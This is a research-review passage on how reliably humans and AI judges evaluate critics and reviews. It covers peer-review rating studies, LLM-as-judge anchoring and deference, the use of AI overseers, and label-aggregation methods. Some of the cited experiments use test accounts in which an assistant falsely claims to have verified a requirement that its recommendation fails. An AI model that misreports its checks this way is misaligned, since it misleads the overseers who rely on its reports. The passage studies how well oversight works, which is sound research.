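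Callaham and colleagues also tested whether simpler measures could replace the ratings: how often a reviewer recommended acceptance, and how often the recommendation matched the editor's decision. Both were poor predictors of how many flaws the reviewer could find, so a critic who usually agrees with the final verdict is not necessarily a good one.

Planted errors also show what reviews leave out. *Keep calm and carry on* describes a study in which researchers added nine major errors to each of three papers and sent them to over 600 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a medical journal. The reviewers found an average of 2.6 to 3.0 of the nine. Someone who rated these reviews without studying the papers would not know that the average review missed about six errors. This may be why padding could so easily raise reviews' coverage scores at NeurIPS.

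A better questionnaire may help evaluators agree. The *BMJ*'s Review Quality Instrument asks several questions about a review, each answered on a five-point scale. *Tools used to assess the quality of peer review reports* (Superchi, González and colleagues, 2019) compiles the evidence on this and 23 other tools. It reports a weighted kappa between raters of 0.83 for a version from 1998, where a near miss counts as partial agreement. For the next version, which van Rooyen and colleagues used in 1999, agreement between two editors ranged from 0.38 to 0.67, depending on the question.

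These figures show that editors can agree moderately well, and sometimes very well, but they don't show that the editors are measuring quality. None of the 24 tools defined quality, and 16 had no instructions for scoring. Of the 18 tools with more than one question, 11 covered how detailed or thorough the comments were, which may lead evaluators to reward length.

The lowest mark on one scale in the survey was for reviews so poor that the journal should consider dropping the reviewer. One possible reason listed for this mark was that the review "totally disagrees with the opinion of other reviewers and editor". A reviewer could therefore get the lowest mark for being the only one to spot a fatal error.

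Unreliable ratings also make it hard to tell whether reforms work. *The Relationship of Previous Training and Experience of Journal Peer Reviewers* (Callaham and Tercier, 2007) compared editors' ratings of 2,856 reviews with the backgrounds of the 306 reviewers who wrote them. Academic rank and formal training in statistics or critical appraisal did not predict the ratings. They may not improve reviewing, or the ratings may have been too noisy to show that they do. Testing reviewers on manuscripts with known flaws could help settle such questions, but only two of the 22 randomised trials in *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* used such manuscripts.

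### Checking premises instead of scoring reviews

Ryu and colleagues propose ReviewScore as an alternative to an overall score. It checks arguments premise by premise and counts an argument as misinformed if any premise is false. An assertion without reasons is misinformed if it is false, and a question is misinformed if the paper already answers it.

*PremiseCheck* (Song, Yan and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to this work, quotes a review comment that shows why premises matter. The reviewer complained that a paper's results were hard to reproduce because the method was "only tested on the Gopher model", which did not seem to be public. This argument has at least three premises: the paper tests only Gopher, Gopher is not public, and results from a private model are hard to reproduce. The last two are plausible, but the first is false, because an appendix repeats the test with another model,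 OPT-6B, using publicly available material.

The reviewer never stated the third premise. ReviewScore tries to find such gaps automatically:

1. A language model reads the paper and the argument, and writes out the premises and the conclusion.
2. The model translates them into formal logic, and a program checks whether the conclusion follows. If it doesn't, a premise is probably missing, so the model tries again.
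3. The model translates the result back into ordinary language and judges whether it still matches what the reviewer meant. If it doesn't, the process starts again, up to a limit of ten attempts.
4. A human or a model scores each premise from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counts as false.

With Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the model, every reconstructed argument passed the logic check. Human annotators gave the reconstructions an average of 4.5 out of 5 for faithfulness to the original.

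The checking was much less reliable. Even after the graduate students rechecked their clearest disagreements, the median agreement within their groups of three was 0.49 by Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that allows for more than two raters. The best group reached 0.66. The students spent 244 hours on 657 points, or about seven minutes per point for each annotator.

Ryu and colleagues then compared eight models with the final human labels. The table gives the range across models. The F1 scores measure how well the models identified misinformed points, and the kappas measure agreement on the five-point scale.

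| | Number of points | F1 | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 143 | 0.48–0.58 | 0.19–0.43 |
| Arguments | 422 | 0.30–0.48 | 0.11–0.40 |
| Assertions without reasons | 92 | 0.00–0.24 | 0.02–0.18 |
| All points | 657 | 0.38–0.48 | 0.26–0.38 |

The models did worst on assertions without reasons. In 36% of the disagreements about these, the assertion was a value judgment or lacked a reason that anyone could check. ReviewScore therefore works least well on unsupported complaints, such as "the contribution is too small", which can still be a reviewer's main reason for rejecting a paper.

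Claude Sonnet 4's overall F1 rose from 0.45 to 0.50 when its input included the authors' replies. The improvement came from arguments, where F1 rose from 0.40 to 0.49, while the result for questions did not change. Authors can point a rater to the passage that refutes an objection, even if they are poor judges of the reviews they receive.

This work is still difficult for newer models. Song and colleagues combined ReviewScore's data with two other sets of expert labels to create a test with 9,267 comments on 217 papers. GPT-5.5 read each paper and estimated whether a comment was factually correct. Its AUROC, which would be 0.5 for random guessing, was 0.63 for reviews in language processing, 0.67 in machine learning and 0.68 in the natural sciences. A much weaker model reached 0.90 when Nie and colleagues had it judge objections to mathematical proofs, so some kinds of objection seem easier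 to check than others. Some of the gap may come from errors in the labels, since experts also find review comments hard to judge.

Factual errors were also rare, at 4.8% of the comments on language processing. Suppose a conference in that field used GPT-5.5 to flag suspicious comments and accepted false alarms on 10% of the sound ones. If the scores for erroneous and sound comments follow bell curves of equal width, GPT-5.5 would catch about 10 of the 48 errors in 1,000 comments and wrongly flag about 95 sound comments, so an area chair would soon learn to ignore the flags.

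In Song and colleagues' system, GPT-5.5 writes out each comment's premises without seeing the paper, and a cheap model called Jev checks each premise against the paper. This was about as accurate as having GPT-5.5 read the paper, at about half the cost. Jev scored only 0.50 to 0.61 when it judged whole comments, so splitting them into premises helps a weak rater perform about as well as a strong one.

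The test also leaves out errors of judgment, such as treating a trivial fault as serious, so even a perfect score would not show that a model can recognise a warranted dismissal.

### AI feedback on real reviews

A conference can use second-order judgments to help reviewers improve their reviews, rather than to score them. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of this at ICLR 2025. The system looked for vague criticisms, misunderstandings that the paper could clear up, and unprofessional remarks. Two copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet drafted feedback, and three more merged the drafts, removed inaccurate or petty points and formatted the result. Reviewers received the feedback privately and could ignore it.

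Reviewers revised 26.6% of the 18,946 reviews that received feedback, compared with 9.4% in the control group. They adopted 12,222 suggestions. Researchers who did not know which version was which found the revised reviews clearer and more informative than the originals.

This shows that many reviewers will act on second-order criticism, but the gain in quality is harder to interpret. Reviewers who revised after feedback lengthened their reviews by 80 words on average. That is a sixth of the padding used in the NeurIPS trial, so length alone would probably have added little to a score out of seven. But when someone compares two versions of the same review, even a small bias toward length can decide which one they prefer. More specific objections are also easier to check, but not necessarily more correct.

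Another way to judge a review is to act on it and see whether the paper gets better. In *AppliedScientist* (Vats, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), an AI system revised 25 rejected and 5 borderline ICLR papers in response to reviews, changing the code and running new experiments as needed. It resolved 128 of 150 weaknesses in how the research was done. The AI reviewer that guided the revisions and a separate AI reviewer that did not both gave the revised papers higher scores.

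The system resolved only 2 of the 18 weaknesses that concerned the idea itself, such as a lack of novelty, partly because Vats and colleagues told it not to change a paper's central contribution. Revision is therefore little help in deciding whether a reviewer was right to call an idea unimportant.

### People and AI supervise each other

Wang, Spinde and colleagues accept that nobody can reliably tell good reviews from bad ones, but still propose limiting a review's influence until someone other than its writer has checked it. The checker asks whether the evidence supports each important criticism, whether the reviewer has understood the paper, and whether the fault justifies the weight the reviewer gives it. These questions come close to the definition of a warranted dismissal. If the reviewer and the checker disagree, the area chair sees both opinions and can give the criticism less weight.

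A small feasibility study published in October 2026 used one paper rejected from ICLR 2025. In the first part, ChatGPT 5.1 criticised the paper without scoring it, and four human supervisors read the critique and chose a score. In the second, the model read the four original human reviews without their scores, inferred the score that best matched each review's text, and looked for problems in the review.

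| Original review | Reviewer's score | Score the AI inferred | Problems the AI reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 6 | Superficial, inaccurate, misguided |
| 2 | 6 | 8 | Superficial |
| 3 | 6 | 6 | Inaccurate, superficial |
| 4 | 8 | 8 | Minor inaccuracy |

On ICLR's scale, 3 means "reject", 6 is just above the acceptance threshold and 8 means "accept". So the first reviewer rejected the paper, but the AI thought the reviewer's critique supported a marginal acceptance. If the AI was right, the written objections did not justify the rejection, and a chair who looked only at the scores would have missed this.

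But the AI may have been lenient. It never inferred a score lower than the reviewer's, and its scores averaged 7, compared with 5.75 for the reviewers. When Wang and colleagues had it score its own critique, it gave the paper an 8 and found no problems with the critique. The four human supervisors read the same critique and gave scores of 5, 5, 5 and 6. The original reviewers also settled on their scores after reading the authors' replies, which the AI did not see, so the mismatch may partly reflect information missing from the reviews.

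Wang and colleagues tried mutual supervision with one paper, four supervisors, one area chair and one model. That sample is far too small to show that mutual supervision improves decisions, and they claim only that it is workable. The area chair, who also recommended rejection, found the job neither easier nor harder than usual.

All four supervisors found their task easier than writing a full review, and three thought it improved the quality of their work. However, two of those three chose a score without opening the paper. The fourth supervisor, who did open it, thought the quality had fallen and was concerned that the AI's critique might be biased.

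## Do second-order raters check the critic or defer?

A second-order label adds information only if the rater's errors differ from the critic's. Suppose 75% of a critic's dismissals are warranted and a rater upholds every dismissal. The rater is right 75% of the time, but the labels don't help anyone find the unwarranted 25%.

OSVerify, meta-verification and debate all depend on someone checking the alleged fault, and peer prediction tries to give raters an incentive to check. Bridging needs less checking, as long as the opposed camps defer to different people. Sceptics expect raters with little time to judge by appearances, as the NeurIPS evaluators did when they rewarded padding.

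A rater can check carefully and still repeat the critic's mistake, especially if both are copies of one model. Deference is easier to detect than a shared mistake, because researchers can keep the evidence fixed and change only the critic's verdict or reputation. If the labels change, the raters were relying on something other than the evidence.

### Discrimination and leniency

Two raters can be equally good at telling warranted dismissals from unwarranted ones and still produce very different labels, because one of them upholds dismissals more readily. Signal detection theory measures these two traits separately. Count a hit when a rater upholds a warranted dismissal, and a false alarm when a rater upholds an unwarranted one. Then:

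d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

c = −½ [z(hits) + z(false alarms)]

The function z turns a proportion into a position on a bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.85) is about 1.04 and z(0.15) is about −1.04. Sensitivity, d′, is 0 for a rater who can't tell the two kinds of dismissal apart, and higher for raters who are better at telling them apart. The criterion, c, is 0 for a rater who is equally likely to make either kind of mistake, and negative for one who is biased towards upholding dismissals.

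| Rater | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks everything | 85% | 15% | 2.07 | 0 |
| Checks everything but is lenient | 95% | 40% | 1.90 | −0.70 |
| Like the first, but accepts half unread | 92.5% | 57.5% | 1.25 | −0.81 |

The first two raters discriminate almost equally well, but the lenient one upholds 40% of the bad dismissals, while the other upholds 15%. In the earlier example of 1,000 claims, 80% of the dismissals upheld by the lenient rater would target a false claim, compared with 91% for the other rater. An employer could fix most of this by asking the lenient rater to apply a stricter standard. That wouldn't be enough for the rater who accepts half the dismissals unread, because not reading them also lowers d′.

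### People who see the answer first

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments on whether people can check an AI model that knows more than they do. In the first, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They gave an answer, talked to OpenAI's GPT-3.5, and answered again. They knew that the model was usually but not always right. It had answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly when the researchers asked it directly.

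People's accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but they would have scored 75% by copying the model's answers. Half of them had first read arguments the model wrote for both answers. This group followed the model less and did better on the questions it had got wrong, but their overall accuracy of 73% was not significantly higher than the other group's 69%. Telling people about a possible £6 bonus made no difference.

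Some people did check. In 72 cases, someone reached the right answer even though the model's original answer was wrong. In 40 of these, they had caught the model contradicting itself or pieced the answer together from several replies. In another 20, the model had given the right answer this time.

The second experiment allowed more time and outside sources. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each. For each question, they read GPT-4's answer, which was again right 75% of the time, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. Half also received GPT-4's suggestions about what to look up. This half scored 73%, and the other half scored 74%. The suggestions may have been poor, since experts thought only about 40% of them would help.

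After researching the model's answer, people became more confident in it, even when it was wrong. This was true even of a group that earned $15 for nearly every correct answer. Recchia and colleagues suspect that people who found support for any part of the answer took it as support for the conclusion. Second-order raters could easily make the same mistake, because a critic can surround a false objection with true statements about the claim.

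The scores also varied little among people who saw only the model's answer, with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, compared with 12 among ten people who researched the same questions without AI. We would expect this if most people usually ended up with the model's answer. The ten averaged 73%, and two of them scored higher than all 106 others. Ten people are too few to support firm conclusions, but raters who reach 73% on their own are far more useful for second-order labels than raters who reach it by following the critic.

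These participants judged answers, whereas the experts in *EduPanel* (2026) checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos. They flagged 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct ratings. In the terms used above, they upheld 90% of good judgments and 56% of bad ones, so d′ was about 1.1 and c about −0.7. They also revised their own ratings about as often when the AI was right (17%) as when it was wrong (21%).

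### AI raters and earlier verdicts

In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight models score 20 texts from 0 to 5. In one condition, the models also saw a note that presented the text as a revision and gave an earlier score, which the researchers had picked at random from below the pass mark of 4. Seven of the eight models gave lower scores with the note, with average drops of up to 0.7 points.

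The next test used 441 marketing messages that people had labelled for compliance with a messaging company's rules. GPT-4.1 corrected 22% of an older classifier's mistakes when it didn't see the classifier's label, and 11% when it did. After seeing a wrong label, it mislabelled 10% of the messages it otherwise judged correctly.

A warning to disregard earlier verdicts prevented the loss of accuracy on these messages, but it didn't reduce the drop in scores on the one text where the researchers tried it. Asking for step-by-step reasoning made that drop larger.

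A judge may even stop using evidence it has been given. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026), four models checked whether answers cited internet standards that were still in force. The models saw the title, date and abstract of both the cited standard and a newer one. Some also saw an entry from a record of replacements, half of which the researchers had deleted. The table shows how many of 24 outdated citations each model caught when the record wrongly listed the old standard as in force.

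| Judge | Documents only | With the record | Record marked as unverified | Record with a warning about gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 18 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 24 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

Gemini could find nearly all the errors by itself, but missed nearly all of them when the record implied there were none. Changing the entry to "no replacement recorded", which was true, raised the number it caught to only 6.

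Marking the record as unverified or warning about gaps restored most of the catches for three of the judges, but it also brought back false alarms. GPT-5.5 judged 48 citations of older standards that were still valid, and the record was correct about all 48. It wrongly objected to 8 of them when it had only the documents, to none when it also had the record, and to 8 when the warning was added. Shah and colleagues think the warning mostly made judges ignore the record rather than weigh it against the documents.

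The same trade-off appears in *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), which tested AI judges that could inspect the evidence. A false claim from an earlier screening could still change their verdicts, but suppressing the influence of such claims also removed some helpful corrections.

### When AI raters become too suspicious

A critic's presentation can distort a label even when the rater does not defer to the critic. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five AI overseers check restaurant recommendations against a user's requirements, such as price and good service. Each wrong recommendation failed exactly one requirement, and the overseer always had a customer review that proved it. Some recommendations came with an account of how the assistant had checked them. When the recommendation was wrong, the most elaborate account falsely claimed that the assistant had verified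 the requirement that the recommendation failed.

In 4,551 judgments, the overseers rejected at least 99% of the wrong recommendations whatever account came with them, but the account did affect how they treated correct ones.

| Account of the checks | Wrong recommendations rejected | Correct ones rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 39% | 2.42 | −0.94 |
| Concise | 99% | 50% | 2.25 | −1.12 |
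| Detailed | 100% | 60% | 2.66 | −1.59 |
| Detailed, with an extra claim of verification | 100% | 60% | 2.68 | −1.58 |

A hit here means rejecting a wrong recommendation, so a more negative c means more suspicion. The overseers could tell right recommendations from wrong ones about as well as before, but they demanded more proof before accepting one. If half the recommendations are wrong, the detailed account is worth including only if missing an error is at least about 15 times as bad as rejecting correct work.

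Most of the change came from three open-weight models. The worst, Qwen3-Next 80B, rejected 58% of correct recommendations when given no account and 96% when given the most elaborate one. It was about as confident when it wrongly rejected a recommendation as when it rightly accepted one, so a user could not have used its confidence to filter out its mistakes. The two Claude Opus models changed much less.

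Part of the problem was how the evidence was presented. For the results in the table, the reviews weren't labeled with the restaurant they described, and about 60% of the explanations for wrong rejections cited this. Adding the restaurant's name to each review eliminated this reason and cut the share of correct recommendations Qwen rejected from 96% to 65% when it was given the most elaborate account. That was still well above the 25% it rejected when given the names but no account. Some overseers seemed to count a requirement as unmet if no review confirmed it.

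Chen and colleagues did not test judgments of critics. If the effect carries over, a critic who lists every check it made could lead some AI raters to overturn warranted dismissals. The overseers could always see the decisive evidence, so the experiment doesn't show whether a polished account can hide an error that takes work to find.

### Judging before seeing the verdict

In Wang and colleagues' feasibility study, four supervisors who all read the same AI critique gave scores that were much closer together than those of the paper's original reviewers. Anchoring would produce this pattern, though four people are too few to prove much. The most obvious remedy is to have raters form their own view before they learn the critic's.

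Raters who commit to an opinion early may cling to it. Liu, Jecmen and colleagues (2023), in *Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review*, tested this in a randomised trial with 108 computer scientists, mostly PhD students. Everyone reviewed the same fake paper, whose main result was an animated chart. Half saw the animation frozen on its first frame, which made the result look much weaker. After this group submitted their scores, the experimenter blamed a technical error, showed them the working chart and let them revise.

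The trial found no significant evidence of anchoring. Reviewers in the frozen-chart group raised their average overall score from 5.5 to 5.9 out of 10, while reviewers who had seen the working chart from the start gave an average of 6.0. A randomly chosen revised score was as likely to be higher as lower than a randomly chosen score from the working-chart group (A = 0.50, p = 0.61).

This is encouraging for the remedy, but the faulty chart had lowered the initial scores by only about half a point, so any anchoring would have been hard to detect. The correction was also unmistakable and the error nobody's fault, unlike in most disputes between a critic and an author. Among the 13 people in each group who were unsure of their reviews, revised scores averaged 5.6, compared with 6.2 in the other group, though such small groups could differ by chance. The reviewers were revising their own opinions,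 so the trial doesn't show how they would have treated a critic's.

The opposite danger is that raters abandon good first judgments. Tang and Lin (2026), in *When Expert Disagreement Hurts*, work out when changing one's mind pays. Suppose a share a of a model's first yes-or-no answers is right, and that on hearing a disagreement it changes a share h of its right answers and a share b of its wrong ones. Its accuracy rises only if (1 − a)b is greater than ah, or:

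b / h > a / (1 − a)

To gain accuracy by revising its answers, a model that starts out 90% accurate must be more than nine times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to abandon a right one. Tang and Lin tested five models on 1,989 questions about medicine, science and law, each with a text that contained the evidence. When another "assistant", described as a specialist, disagreed without giving a reason, all five models lost accuracy, by 2 to 16 percentage points. In a smaller test of four newer models, all but Claude Opus 4.8 lost accuracy.

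The effect was larger in a test where the specialist also gave an argument. GPT-4o-mini changed 70% of its wrong answers but also 28% of its right ones. Since 92% of its answers had been right, its accuracy fell by about 20 points. An organiser who asks raters to judge first should therefore not let a later judgment replace the first.

Hiding a verdict from the rater may not remove its influence. *Who Makes the Decision?* (Chaughule, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies a system that looks for illicit Bitcoin transactions, in which one AI agent gathers evidence about a transaction and another judges it. The judge mostly followed an earlier detector's risk score when it could see the score. When the researchers hid the score, one judge, Qwen2.5 14B, still flagged 72% of lawful transactions with high scores, compared with 37% of those with low scores.

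The agent that gathered the evidence had seen the score, and its investigations varied with the score, for instance in how many wallets it looked up. Such features alone predicted whether a lawful transaction had a high or low score, with an AUROC of 0.80. Similarly, a rater who sees only the passages a critic picked out has already learned a good deal about the critic's verdict.

### Hiding who the critic is

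There is good evidence that a critic's apparent status influences AI raters. Tang and Lin gave models identical arguments attributed to either an anonymous assistant or a specialist. Three models changed their answers 4 to 6 percentage points more often for the specialist. For four newer models, the average difference was 2 points. *Who Endorsed It?* (2026) likewise found that models departed further from their own reasoning when the endorser seemed to rank higher.

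Status seems to do the most harm when no one offers a correct answer. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) measured how strongly models endorsed falsehoods after seeing other models' answers. When all those answers were wrong, adding an authority label raised average endorsement from 0.26 to 0.40 on a scale of 0 to 1. When at least some were right, the label made almost no difference.

A critic's stated confidence also affects how often a model changes its answer. When Tang and Lin said the specialist "may be wrong", Claude Sonnet 4 changed its answer 1.4% of the time instead of 7.8%, and the newer GPT-5.6 Terra did so 9.2% of the time instead of 13.6%. The specialist's answer and the evidence were the same in both conditions.

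People may have a similar weakness. Participants in *Label Over Logic?* (2026) were slightly less confident when judging comments with a logical fallacy, but only if the comments had no source label.

Hiding the critic's identity discards some information. In *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026), attributing an opinion to human experts made it more influential whether it was right or wrong, so naming a critic with a good record could help raters. But a critic's reputation is the same for its good and bad dismissals, so it can't help a rater tell them apart. An organiser who knows the critic's record can account for it after collecting the labels.

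### Quoting or testing the disputed step

Asking raters to explain their judgments doesn't ensure that they check the critic. In *Think Before You Accept* (2026), students had to justify in writing their decisions to accept or reject an AI system's suggestions about their proposals. When they accepted flawed suggestions, they most often wrote a brief, vague endorsement, and sometimes repeated the system's reasoning.

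A required quotation is easier to verify, but it may be irrelevant. Chaughule and colleagues gave AI judges regulations that did not apply to the case. In 103 of the 138 cases that Llama 3.1 70B flagged, it quoted one of these regulations word for word as the reason. Every quotation passed the system's check, which only confirmed that the text existed.

Tang and Lin told models to change an answer only if the evidence itself supported the change. When the dissenter gave no argument, three models abandoned 76 right answers with this instruction, compared with 171 without it. The instruction worked less well when the dissenter gave an argument. Claude Sonnet 4 moved to a wrong answer 20% of the time instead of 25%, and the four newer models showed no significant change. This is a serious weakness for second-order labels, because critics nearly always give reasons.

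Testing the disputed step looks more promising, since the judges who benefited from debate were the ones who nearly always did their own work. But raters can run the wrong tests. In 35–70% of the cases where Elasky and colleagues' judges accepted a faulty program, they had run only the examples the debaters supplied. Raters should therefore have to devise at least one test of their own. None of these studies compared raters who had to do this with raters who could choose whether to, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

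### Setting the criteria first

In *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Dietz (2026) argues against having people correct an AI judge's verdicts, because they see the verdict before forming an opinion. In her prototype, experts first write down what a good answer must contain and should avoid. A model may tidy the wording but can't add criteria. It then looks for each item in the answers, and the experts can inspect the passages it matched.

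Nobody has tested whether this produces more accurate labels than correcting an AI judge. The best evidence for the second step comes from Kong and colleagues' work on mathematical proofs, where people nearly always agreed with a model's comparisons of critiques with expert notes.

To use the method on dismissals, an expert could list the faults that would justify rejecting a claim before anyone reads the critique. A model would then only have to check whether the critic's objection is on the list. This prevents a persuasive critic from influencing the expert's list, but writing it takes as much expertise as reviewing the claim from scratch. If the critic finds a fault the expert missed, the objection won't be on the list, and someone will still have to judge it after reading the critique.

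## Is there a right answer when experts disagree?

An expert's list of disqualifying faults works as an answer key only if other experts would have listed much the same faults. If every dismissal is either warranted or not, disagreement between experts is noise, and the task is to infer the true label from unreliable reports. But if competent people can reasonably weigh the same fault differently, information is lost when their judgments are reduced to a single label.

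Suppose seven out of ten experts say that a missing experiment justifies rejecting a paper, and three say it doesn't. If there is a true label that each expert independently gets right 80% of the time, and half of all dismissals are warranted, the odds are 256 to 1 that this dismissal is warranted. If the experts simply have different standards, the best summary is that 70% of them would reject the paper, and more labels won't move that figure towards 100%.

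### Estimating a hidden label

In 1979, the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published the classic model for recovering true labels from noisy ones. They designed it for medical records, where doctors who question the same patient may write down different answers. The model gives each rater a confusion matrix, a table of how often the rater chooses each label for each true label. A lenient rater's matrix, for example, would show many unwarranted dismissals labelled "warranted".

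Calculating these matrices requires the true labels, and estimating the true labels requires the matrices. The method therefore starts from a rough guess, such as the share of raters who said "warranted", and alternates between two steps:

1. Treat the current probabilities as correct, and calculate each rater's confusion matrix and the overall share of warranted dismissals, π.
2. Use the matrices and π to recalculate the probability that each dismissal is warranted.

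For the second step, the formula is:

P(warranted) = πW / (πW + (1 − π)U)

W is the probability that the raters would give these labels if the dismissal were warranted, and U is the corresponding probability if it were unwarranted. Each is the product of one entry from each rater's matrix.

In an invented example, three raters judge five dismissals, of which only the first two are warranted. Rater A judges all five correctly, while B and C each catch one of the three bad dismissals.

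| Dismissal | A | B | C | Starting guess | After one pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | warranted | warranted | warranted | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | warranted | warranted | warranted | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | unwarranted | unwarranted | warranted | 33% | 23% |
| 4 | unwarranted | warranted | unwarranted | 33% | 23% |
| 5 | unwarranted | warranted | warranted | 67% | 64% |

The starting guesses add up to 3.33 warranted dismissals and 1.67 unwarranted ones, so π is 0.67. B called dismissals 1, 2, 4 and 5 warranted, and these account for 3 of the 3.33 warranted dismissals and 1 of the 1.67 unwarranted ones. B's estimated rates of saying "warranted" are therefore 90% for warranted dismissals and 60% for unwarranted ones. C's rates are the same, and A's are 60% and 0%.

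For dismissal 5, πW is 0.67 × 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.216, and (1 − π)U is 0.33 × 1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.12. The new probability is 0.216 / 0.336, or 64%. It drops below 50% on the fourth pass and then approaches 0. The final result matches A's judgment rather than the majority's, because B and C have each approved a dismissal that both other raters rejected.

Now suppose C had caught dismissal 3 instead of dismissal 4. C is as accurate as before but makes the same mistakes as B. Dismissals 4 and 5 both start at 67%, rise to 83% after one pass and 95% after two, and end at 100%. The method rates B and C as perfect and estimates that A rejects half of all warranted dismissals.

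It goes wrong because it assumes that raters err independently given the true label. Adding raters who share a bias would only make the wrong answer look more certain. A shared taste for long critiques, like the one evaluators showed at NeurIPS, could have this effect.

A gold label can help a great deal. If the organiser knows that dismissal 4 was unwarranted and keeps its probability of being warranted at 0, the probability for dismissal 5 falls to 47% after one pass and keeps falling. In this example, one known answer is enough to reveal the mistake that B and C share, though real data would need more.

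### Separating mistakes from differences

*VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) allowed for more than one valid label. Four annotators read 500 pairs of statements and decided whether the second statement follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither ("neutral"). They could choose several labels for a pair and wrote a one-sentence explanation for each label, 1,933 in all.

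At least a month later, the same people saw all the explanations, including their own, without names and judged whether each one made sense for its label. These 7,732 judgments are second-order labels. A label counted as an error if, and only if, everyone who had given it now rejected their own explanation, whatever the others thought.

One pair consists of the statements that newspaper preprints might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents each and that they can cost as much as $5. One annotator labeled the pair a contradiction. Two others had pointed out that the first statement gives no maximum price, and in the second round the annotator who chose "contradiction" rejected their own explanation. Two of the other three annotators still accepted it, so a majority vote among those three would have kept a label that its author had withdrawn.

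| | Different labels per pair | Agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) |
|---|---|---|
| All labels | 1.76 | 0.35 |
| After removing those their authors withdrew | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| Only those that most other annotators accepted | 1.28 | 0.69 |

About 15% of the labels were errors. If every pair had exactly one right answer, removing the errors would have left one label per pair, but it eliminated only about a third of the excess. Weber-Genzel and colleagues call the rest human label variation, meaning that people choose different labels for valid reasons. They deliberately used pairs on which earlier annotators had disagreed, so this variation is probably less common elsewhere. The rise in agreement is also partly automatic, since they removed labels that people had rejected.

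Some annotators may have stood by a mistaken explanation out of stubbornness, and others may have given up a reasonable one after seeing that everyone else disagreed. The method works only if annotators reconsider their explanations without simply deferring to the others.

Weber-Genzel and colleagues also tested how well the annotators could spot each other's errors. They ranked the labels from most to least suspicious and counted the errors among the top 100. Ranking by the other annotators' judgments of the explanations found 47 errors, while ranking by the votes of 100 crowdworkers found 35. Most of this advantage came from using trained annotators, whose first-round votes alone found 42. GPT-4, which also read the explanations, found 46.

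The same two rounds could work for dismissals. Each rater would label a dismissal and give a reason, then later judge everyone's reasons. If the only rater who said "unwarranted" admits missing a paragraph, the organiser can delete that label. If raters on both sides stand by their reasons, the organiser should keep both labels.

Researchers can also combine this approach with statistical estimates of error. In Dawid and Skene's basic model, each rater's error rates stay the same however hard the item is. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) uses the two rounds of VariErr to estimate each item's difficulty and lasting differences between annotators.

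### Which research idea is better?

Judgments of research ideas are harder to check, because it may take years to learn whether an idea was good. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models could choose between AI safety research proposals as experienced researchers would. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals from 45 prompts that each described a research problem. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Each proposal had four scorers, who scored it alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

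The test has 92 pairs of proposals. The gold label for each pair comes from one researcher, who was strongly confident after the discussion and had scored the proposals at least two points apart. The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the same proposal as the researcher 60% of the time. The other 18 models scored between 41% and 59%, and with so few pairs, each score could be off by about 10 points. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although they were among the best models on general tests of AI agents.

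Baig and colleagues estimate that human researchers would agree with the gold labels 77% of the time. They compared the labels with scores drawn at random from researchers outside the original discussion, because often no single outside researcher had scored both proposals in a pair. For the 50 pairs where one had, agreement was 83%.

These figures describe unusually clear cases. The next table shows how often researchers agreed with others outside their discussion about two proposals for the same prompt.

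| Preferences included | Agreement |
|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 53% |
| All, after discussion | 49% |
| Strongly confident, before discussion | 59% |
| Strongly confident, after discussion | 68% |
| Strongly confident, after discussion, at least two points apart | 83% |

Overall, researchers agreed about as often as they would by chance, and discussion did not change this. Agreement rose only among those who were strongly confident, and the last row is based on only 18 comparisons. About 5% of the preferences researchers expressed after discussion met both conditions in that row.

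More time might have helped. On the forum LessWrong, a reader of *TASTE* worked out that researchers spent only about 10 minutes on each proposal, including the discussion, and argued that neither the researchers nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion.

### What 77% means for dismissals

Suppose a critic dismisses a research idea as not worth pursuing, and a researcher labels the dismissal right or wrong. If these judgments are like these preferences, a second researcher would disagree with about a quarter of the labels even in the clearest cases, and about half in ordinary ones. A model that matches 77% of the labels in the clearest cases would therefore do about as well as a second researcher.

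But a judge could score higher than 77%. If one proposal in each pair really is better, and researchers are equally accurate and err independently, then 77% agreement means each is right about 87% of the time. A perfect judge would also score about 87%, because the other 13% of the gold labels would be wrong. Fable 5, which scored 60%, would be picking the better proposal about 64% of the time.

If the researchers simply have different tastes, a model could beat 77% by learning whose taste each label reflects, without becoming a better judge of research. One researcher supplied 38 of the 92 labels. When Baig and colleagues gave models examples of individual researchers' scores, the models' explanations often relied on which techniques a researcher seemed to like.

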